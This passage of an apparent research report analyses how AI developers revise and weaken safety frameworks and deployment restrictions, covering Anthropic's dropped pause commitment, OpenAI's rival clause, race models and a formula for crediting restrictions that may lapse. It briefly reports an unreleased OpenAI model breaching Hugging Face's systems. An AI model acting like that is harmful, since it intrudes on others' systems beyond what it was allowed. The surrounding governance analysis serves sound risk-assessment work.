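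The study's main limitation is that no human coded the documents independently of Zhu. Anthropic's model Claude assisted with the first pass, using Zhu's rules, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. The reliability checks compared Zhu's codes with those of two other Claude models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, both models scored at least 0.92 on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They scored about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

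The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the finding that developers describe weakenings less clearly. The share of changes that developers left out entirely also fell from 53% to 30% during Zhu's reviews, so that figure depends heavily on how a coder treats vague wording. Models from one company can agree closely and still share a misreading, but anyone can check for one because Zhu published the documents and every code.

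Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a policy file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but one that Meta made in March 2025 narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones. An analyst who credits a commitment should save a copy of the file and note the date.

### Learning or weakening

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, which let the researchers compare the old and new wording.

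| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind | A model's safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI research mentioned progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
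| Google DeepMind | Three named councils had oversight | An "appropriate governance function" has it |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.)

These edits all reduced the developers' scores, but Stelling and colleagues caution that the changes may not reflect lower standards inside the companies. A developer may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, or it may have changed only what it tells the public. Google DeepMind's edited sentence would be the same whether the company dropped the twofold figure because nobody could measure it reliably or because it was getting close to it.

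A change log with reasons would give outsiders something to check. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". If the company had instead written that its staff could not agree on the 2020–2024 rate, other researchers could have tried to measure that rate. A stated reason may be incomplete or self-serving, but outsiders can still compare it with what the developer does next.

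Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a better example, because the company explained at length why it was dropping its commitments to pause. But by Zhu's count, Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, despite running to more than 14,000 words. For instance, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

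The two studies overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. Zhu traced the same xAI and Google DeepMind revisions and drew some of the examples that guided the coding from tables by Stelling and colleagues.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI argues that such a release could greatly increase the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

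Before loosening its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly if it relies on the clause, so outsiders should learn of it. The clause also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what other companies do, so a forecast has to include the chance that any rival with a similar model releases it unprotected. Loosening safeguards under the clause would count as planned widening by the definitions used here, but the test is loose because OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and "more protective than the rival" is a low bar if the rival has almost no safeguards.

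OpenAI measured its risk against competitors', and Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They warn that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued by contrast that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

OpenAI listed the clause in its change log but left out other changes. The beta version promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test OpenAI's models, while version 2 leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. None of the log's twelve items mentions this change. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

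Counting weakened commitments can also miss improvements in the document as a whole. Zhu coded 30 of the 32 changes to OpenAI's existing commitments as weakenings, removals or relocations. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of AI companies' safety policies, called the new version clearly better. He thought it connected tests with safeguards more sensibly, and it covered the risk of misaligned models inside the company. He still considered it totally inadequate and too vague to be much of a commitment.

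### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. The restriction was conditional and would limit the company only if it fell behind on safeguards.

Anthropic loosened the commitment in two steps. Version 2.0, in October 2024, let the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve temporary measures when the required safeguards were not ready, as long as those measures gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still promised a pause in some cases, such as when a new model needed stronger security than the company had.

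Version 3.0 removed the unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development, as needed, only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. It also said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable.

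Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always said the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. If Karnofsky is right, an analyst in 2023 should have given these commitments less than full credit, because the text already included a condition for revising them that depended on companies Anthropic did not control.

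The commitment lasted 13 months if the temporary measures of 2024 ended it, and 29 months if the 2026 revision did. Neither period tested whether Anthropic would honor a costly pause.

### Military and weapons use

Usage policies limit exposure more directly than safety frameworks do, because they rule out whole categories of work. Developers sometimes move a risk from one kind of document to the other. For example, OpenAI took persuasion out of its safety framework and said it would handle the risk partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

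Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's use policy banned "military and warfare" use as well as weapons development. The company then rewrote the policy and dropped the general ban on military use. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer. A spokesperson later said that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as a project with the US defense research agency DARPA to protect open-source software.

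After OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in January 2024, a military customer could use its models for logistics or cybersecurity but still not to develop weapons. Military use then grew gradually. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril on anti-drone systems, and in June 2025 it won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. An analyst would have been too early to assume that military exposure jumped in January 2024, and wrong to keep it at zero through 2025.

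Google's ban lasted longer, at six years and eight months. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, the company listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025.

In its place, Google promised to use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

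OpenAI kept a narrower prohibition, whereas Google replaced its prohibition with a review process. As with the approval steps that replaced access limits on agents, a risk model would need a figure for the share of harmful projects the review stops, and Google has published none.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Developers' promises about their own conduct now have some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues write that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

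The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must include a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

These duties make it easier to see when a developer drops a commitment, but neither stops the developer from weakening its framework. The California fine may discourage a company from breaking a promise that is still in its published text, but the company can avoid the fine by changing the text first. The law could even encourage vaguer promises, since those are harder to break.

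Outsiders also learn of changes late. Under the 30-day rule, they could go on crediting a commitment for a month after it ended. In Europe, the regulator learns of changes sooner, but the public may not learn of them at all.

There is no sign yet that the duties have changed how developers revise their policies. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before 2026 for which they published an account, and 67% in the five since then. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterward. These groups of revisions are too small, and the companies in them too different, to show that the law had no effect.

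Zhu also found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which loosened 24 commitments six months after the California law took effect. The lack of an account does not prove a violation, because the law does not define "material modification".

Developers have also begun to keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* still sets out the company's own approach, which may go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and in February 2026 it moved its commitments on security audits there without saying so in its account of the revision. It has since withdrawn the compliance framework's three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. If the legal duties apply only to the compliance documents,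 a developer could revise its voluntary framework without having to explain the changes.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would do most of this automatically, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter and in which direction they change the policy. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of those five revisions. Its redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries failed to identify two of them clearly.

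### Why weaker wording is not the same as more exposure

Many of the commitments that developers weakened do not directly affect how much people use a model. For example, Google DeepMind stopped naming its oversight councils, which did not give anyone more access. Of the 480 material changes in Zhu's study, including additions, 129 fell into the two categories most likely to contain limits on use: safeguards and deployment measures, and the actions required after a test result. The rest covered matters such as testing methods, disclosure, security and internal governance.

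Even the end of Anthropic's pause commitment had no immediate effect on exposure. In January 2026, an analyst might have seen a 10% chance that the commitment would force a pause during the year, and expected a pause to halve the year's exposure. The commitment would then reduce expected exposure by 5%, assuming Anthropic was certain to keep it. Removing it in February would undo at most that 5% reduction.

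About six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic made its next major release more restricted, offering Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. A risk model that treated the February revision as an increase in exposure would have had the direction wrong for Anthropic's most capable model that spring. The revision is better evidence about how long restrictions last, since a company that has rewritten one inconvenient limit may rewrite others.

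A commitment can also fail while its wording stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, the higher of its two danger thresholds. On August 18, 2026, the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it still cited the April 2025 framework. Comparing successive versions of the framework would not have revealed this failure, because there was no new version.

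OpenAI's conduct had meanwhile become stricter than its published text. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These steps limited development and internal testing, so an analyst should not count them as a reduction in customers' exposure.

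## Testimony and theory on commercial pressure as the cause

Comparing versions of a policy shows what a developer changed, but rarely why. Loosening has two main explanations. One is that developers fear losing ground to rivals, so they drop limits they would otherwise have kept. The other is that they learn from use that a limit is unnecessary or that a better safeguard can replace it.

The reason a developer loosens a restriction matters to a risk model because it affects the event rate. If the developer has learned how to prevent the harm, the event rate should have fallen by the time exposure rises. If it is responding to a rival's product launch, exposure rises and the event rate may not have fallen.

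### What each explanation predicts

The case for learning from use is that some harms are hard to foresee. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to attract propagandists, for example, and found people using it to advertise dubious medical products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, some people in the field share OpenAI's view that releasing a model publicly, after addressing some of the predictable risks, is the only way to assess real-world harm. On this view, a launch restriction gives the developer time to observe a small group of users before admitting more.

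The weakness of this argument is that later users may differ from the first ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that easier interfaces bring in people with little technical skill, including some who want to cause harm. A company that had spent a year watching professional programmers use its model would know little about these new users.

| | If competition is the cause | If learning is the cause |
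|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a rival's launch or a loss of customers | Soon after new results from tests or use |
| Stated reasons | Demand, market position, or vague claims about safety | Specific findings that outsiders could check |
| Replacement safeguards | None, or only ones that don't slow users down | Aimed at the harms that early use revealed |
| Direction of change | Nearly always looser | Sometimes tighter |

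A company's stated reason for loosening a limit is the weakest of these tests, because a company that did so to catch up with a rival would still prefer to attribute the change to better safety.

The two explanations also overlap. Learning from users is commercially valuable, so a developer can sincerely want to learn from a release and also be trying to beat its competitors. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that user feedback had given OpenAI an advantage over Google and Meta. At the chatbot company Character.AI, engagement rose by more than 30% the first time its founder, Noam Shazeer, used such feedback.

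Even a company without rivals has some reason to loosen its deployment restrictions, because it would still prefer earlier rewards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into this preference, the danger that each company imposes on others, and the contest itself.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google's release of its chatbot Bard is the best-documented case of a company accepting more risk because of a rival. Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. In August 2022, Google let consumers try a limited version of a later model, LaMDA. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and within weeks Google declared a "code red".

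An internal slide presentation from that winter is stronger evidence than later recollections, because Google's staff prepared it for colleagues. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, Google prioritized accuracy and safety for a planned search chatbot but set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it. The presentation also said Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take, and it described a "Green Lane" for faster reviews.

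Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers for an investigation that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her staff that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. She said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness.

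In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that she had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to release an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the final decision. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

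Gennai had her own conduct to defend, and some of the anonymous critics may have been people whose advice Google had rejected. But her reply implies that the reviewers did object. The New York Times also reviewed a recording in which she told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had said "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line" to the executives who review new technology. Gennai was repeating someone else's words, but to colleagues rather than reporters.

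Some evidence suggests that Google was going to loosen its limits even without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA to the general public by the end of 2022. His judgment is open to question because he had also come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, but a release plan is easier to report accurately. If he was right, ChatGPT may have affected how much risk Google accepted more than the timing of its release.

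Google's earlier caution may have been commercial too. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out of its ethics team, told the Washington Post that the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Gebru had a grievance against Google, but some people inside the company also blamed the slow releases on fear of bad publicity. A restriction meant to protect a company's reputation may last only until the company has more to lose by keeping it than by dropping it.

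Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in a March 2023 email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later, and that a lead of weeks could be decisive. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, said that six years of work on ethics had allowed it to move "nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limit to 15 turns in the same month, but no evidence connects the email to that decision.

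### Testing and approvals at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework.

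People involved in the process described the testing itself as less thorough, though testers have reason to want more time and staff than they get. Fewer days do not necessarily mean worse tests, because a company can automate work that once took months. OpenAI could also argue that it learns more from a limited release than from another month of testing, but this depends on the release staying limited while it learns.

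Sworn testimony about OpenAI's internal approvals came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. TokenFeed, a much weaker source, reports that she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, in which case the review depended on one executive insisting on it.

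Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's board had evaluated it, according to AIChief. Campbell said the model posed no significant risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also gave the "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. She was willing to concede points that helped OpenAI, which makes the rest of her account more credible.

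Musk's lawyer also alleged, with less evidence, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert witness called such conduct unacceptable, but the expert was assuming that the lawyer would prove the facts.

Both sides had interests at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk was seeking tens of billions of dollars in damages and that OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor. Murati had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive in 2023 and later founded her own AI company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle what happened in OpenAI's safety reviews, because the case was about whether OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company.

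A skipped review is also ambiguous evidence of motive, because it could result from a rush to beat a rival, a partner acting on its own, or a belief that the model was harmless.

People who resigned have been more direct about motives. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites several departures from AI companies between 2024 and 2026. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The paper also cites a February 2026 report of employees leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI amid safety concerns.

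Former employees can speak more freely than current employees, who depend on the company for their pay. But worried people are more likely to leave, so several resignations are poor evidence of what most employees think. Former colleagues may also influence one another, in which case five similar accounts are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

### A race between developers

Competition could weaken caution even if everyone involved cared about safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. It has five rules:

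1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing.

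Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

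se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table uses µ = 1 and e = 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own.

| Number of teams | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 80% |

More rivals lower the safety level because each team is less likely to win. Each team therefore gives less weight to the danger of its own AI, while the benefit of a shortcut stays the same.

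When the teams know one another's capabilities, a closer rival also lowers the leader's safety level. The strongest team wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the second team won't try to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its level to just below 0.2, which would give it just under a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the second team, so overtaking isn't worthwhile. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

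More information can therefore make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises from zero when neither team knows anyone's capability to 42% when both teams know everyone's capability.

These percentages depend on the chosen values and are not estimates of the actual chance of an AI disaster. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products for years and can lose customers if a product causes harm. If the safety level stands for how tightly a developer restricts its AI system, the model gives a reason to expect weaker restrictions as rivals multiply or catch up, but it does not estimate how much weaker they would be.

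### When developers can stay cautious

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs costly for their makers. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people. They also acknowledge that being first may not help much, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes.

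Where the pressure to be first is strong, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Let p be the probability that a rival stays cautious. The company receives a if both are cautious, b if it is cautious alone, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Caution pays when:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose the values are 10, 2, 8 and 4. Caution is the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. If cutting corners alone becomes more profitable, raising c from 8 to 9, the threshold rises to 67%. Once c reaches 10, any doubt about the rival's caution makes cutting corners the better choice.

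Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate, which correspond to raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d. A fine for unsafe products, for instance, lowers c and d. Companies can also police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare a US nuclear industry body with a similar program in the chemicals industry. The nuclear body has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

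At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Nobody was offering one, so their answers didn't commit them to anything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms advancing a technology that could end both firms' profits.

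While the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a delay, or doubts that the other is rational, they may keep racing until a disaster happens.

The two models concern different information, so this result need not contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. If the same holds for deployment, a restriction that outsiders can verify may help rivals keep theirs, while news that a rival has nearly caught up may make firms less likely to keep their own. The analogy is loose because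 the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested similar ideas by having pairs of people compete in a race game. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also gave a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

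The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round.

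The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The experiment does suggest that people playing a game copy a rival's risk-taking, but companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, customers and regulators.

### Promises that are costly to keep

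Besides competition and learning, time inconsistency might also cause a restriction to end early. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. A promise to restrict a model can have this problem because much of the benefit comes when the developer makes the promise, while the drawbacks come later.

Suppose a developer promises to limit a model to vetted customers for a year. The promise earns $50 million worth of goodwill from regulators, employees and partners, and the restriction costs $3 million a month in lost sales, or $36 million in total. The promise is worth making even if the developer has to keep it.

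After six months, the developer has already received the goodwill, and keeping the promise would cost another $18 million. If breaking it would do only $10 million of reputational damage, the developer is better off breaking it, even though it has learned nothing new about the model and no rival has launched anything.

A rival can make a promise harder to keep. If breaking a promise would cost a developer $25 million, the developer would keep it under the original conditions, when keeping it costs less than that. But if a rival's launch raised the sales lost by keeping the promise to $5 million a month, the remaining cost of keeping it would be $30 million, and the developer would break it.

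OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, when it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The promise required almost no sacrifice when OpenAI made it, but would require the most once another project came that close.

A developer can make such a promise more credible by ensuring it has more to lose from breaking it, for example through a contract with penalties, or by giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release. An analyst forecasting how long a restriction will last should therefore consider what the developer would lose by dropping it in the tenth month, which may have little to do with how sincere the developer was at launch.

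### Normalization of deviance

A restriction can also weaken without anyone deciding to trade safety for money. Barkett and colleagues apply the concept of normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a practice that violates safety norms because nothing terrible happens when they engage in it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

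For years, engineers had documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Under pressure from a slipping schedule, managers began asking for proof that a launch was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe. The night before *Challenger* flew, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers who sincerely believed the launch was safe overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

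The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three used earlier for GPT-2, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that encourage the process: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organizational structure that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. They find all four in AI development. They also say that several former employees of AI companies describe standards slipping as successive deployments passed without visible trouble.

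As of August 2019, OpenAI intended to release the full GPT-2 model unless something changed its mind. This resembles the change in the burden of proof at NASA. Barkett and colleagues recommend instead that each step of a staged release require positive evidence of safety, and that the people with authority to stop a release be independent of those who want to ship it.

The historical cases Barkett and colleagues use are *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. All three cases ended in disaster, and an organization that relaxed a needless rule and never had an accident would not have attracted the same scrutiny, so they cannot be used to estimate a lapse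 rate for AI restrictions. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the process in every industry it covered, but researchers who apply the concept to an organization probably expect to find it there.

Normalization is hard to distinguish from learning because both can begin with a period of uneventful use. Barkett and colleagues suggest that learning should follow new safety information, while normalization should follow competitive events. This check is useful, but it could miss a company that grows complacent in a quiet market. A better test is whether the developer would probably have noticed the harm if it had occurred during the uneventful period.

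### Three releases as tests

Bard fits the competition explanation best. Google raised its tolerance for risk within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and its internal safety evidence pointed against release. One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. According to employees, Google's leaders concluded that the public might forgive the flaws of a product labeled an experiment. Google still limited the release by adding guardrails and opening Bard only to some users at first.

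The evidence on DALL-E 2 is much less clear. OpenAI opened sign-ups 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release, but this timing is only weak evidence that it was responding to a rival. Midjourney had also opened its beta in July, and a date picked at random between DALL-E 2's launch and the end of its waitlist would have had about a 45% chance of falling within 40 days after one of the two rival releases. Even if competition guaranteed such timing, observing it would only slightly more than double the odds in favor of competition over learning. OpenAI had also begun inviting a million people before Stable Diffusion came out. It credited better safety systems for allowing it to open sign-ups, but that explanation is hard to check without published test results.

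Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code fits the learning explanation better. Anthropic measured how often people and its classifier caught the same dangerous commands, then replaced the weaker check with the stronger one. Competition alone would not lead us to expect such a study, or a change that tightened restrictions for people who had been skipping permission checks. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, because fewer interruptions made the product more attractive. It also chose which results to publish, and might not have published a study that favored manual approval.

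## A mathematical model of restrictions that may lapse

An analyst who expects a restriction to lapse, but doesn't know when, can still calculate how much credit to give it. The calculation needs three inputs: how much use would occur without the restriction, how much would occur under it, and the probability that it is still in force at each date. Developers seldom publish the first two, and nobody has measured lapse rates well enough to supply the third. The worked examples therefore use illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real model, to show which inputs matter most.

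### From persistence to credit

Credit for a restriction only makes sense for a stated period. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected harm over a specified time horizon and notes that risk can change with deployment conditions. *R-BED* (2026) also fixes a time horizon, along with a unit of exposure, before multiplying any probabilities.

Let t be the number of months since launch, and define:

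- x_U(t), the monthly exposure without the restriction
- x_R(t), the monthly exposure while the restriction is in force
- S(t), the persistence at time t

At time t, exposure is x_R with probability S and x_U with probability 1 − S. The expected exposure is therefore:

S·x_R + (1 − S)·x_U = x_U − S(x_U − x_R)

The last term is the exposure that the restriction is expected to prevent. If the event rate is constant, it multiplies every term equally and cancels out of the credit:

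credit = ∫ S(x_U − x_R) dt ÷ ∫ x_U dt

The integral sign means adding up over every moment in the period. Models often assume a constant event rate. For example, *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance in which AI catastrophes occur at a constant average rate, though it calls the model simplistic.

When the end date is known, the formula reduces to the first section's arithmetic. A 90% cut that lasts three months of a year gets a credit of 0.9 × 3/12, or 22.5%.

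When the date is unknown, the simplest assumption is a constant lapse rate λ, which makes persistence e^(−λt). Suppose the median duration is six months. Then λ is ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116 a month, and persistence halves every six months, from 50% at month 6 to about 6% at month 24. (The earlier table of mostly OpenAI restrictions also had a six-month median, but the figure here is only illustrative.)

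Over 24 months, the average persistence is:

(1 − 1/16) ÷ (0.1155 × 24) = 0.338

A restriction that cuts exposure by 90% therefore earns a credit of 0.9 × 0.338, or about 30%.

A credit that never expires understates the risk when a restriction may lapse. *Belief at Risk* (2026) represents all of an AI agent's controls, including tool restrictions, with a single effectiveness figure, so controls rated at 0.8 leave 20% of the original risk. If an analyst rated the restriction in the example at 0.9 and never changed the rating, the estimate would include only 10% of the unrestricted risk, when the correct share is 70%.

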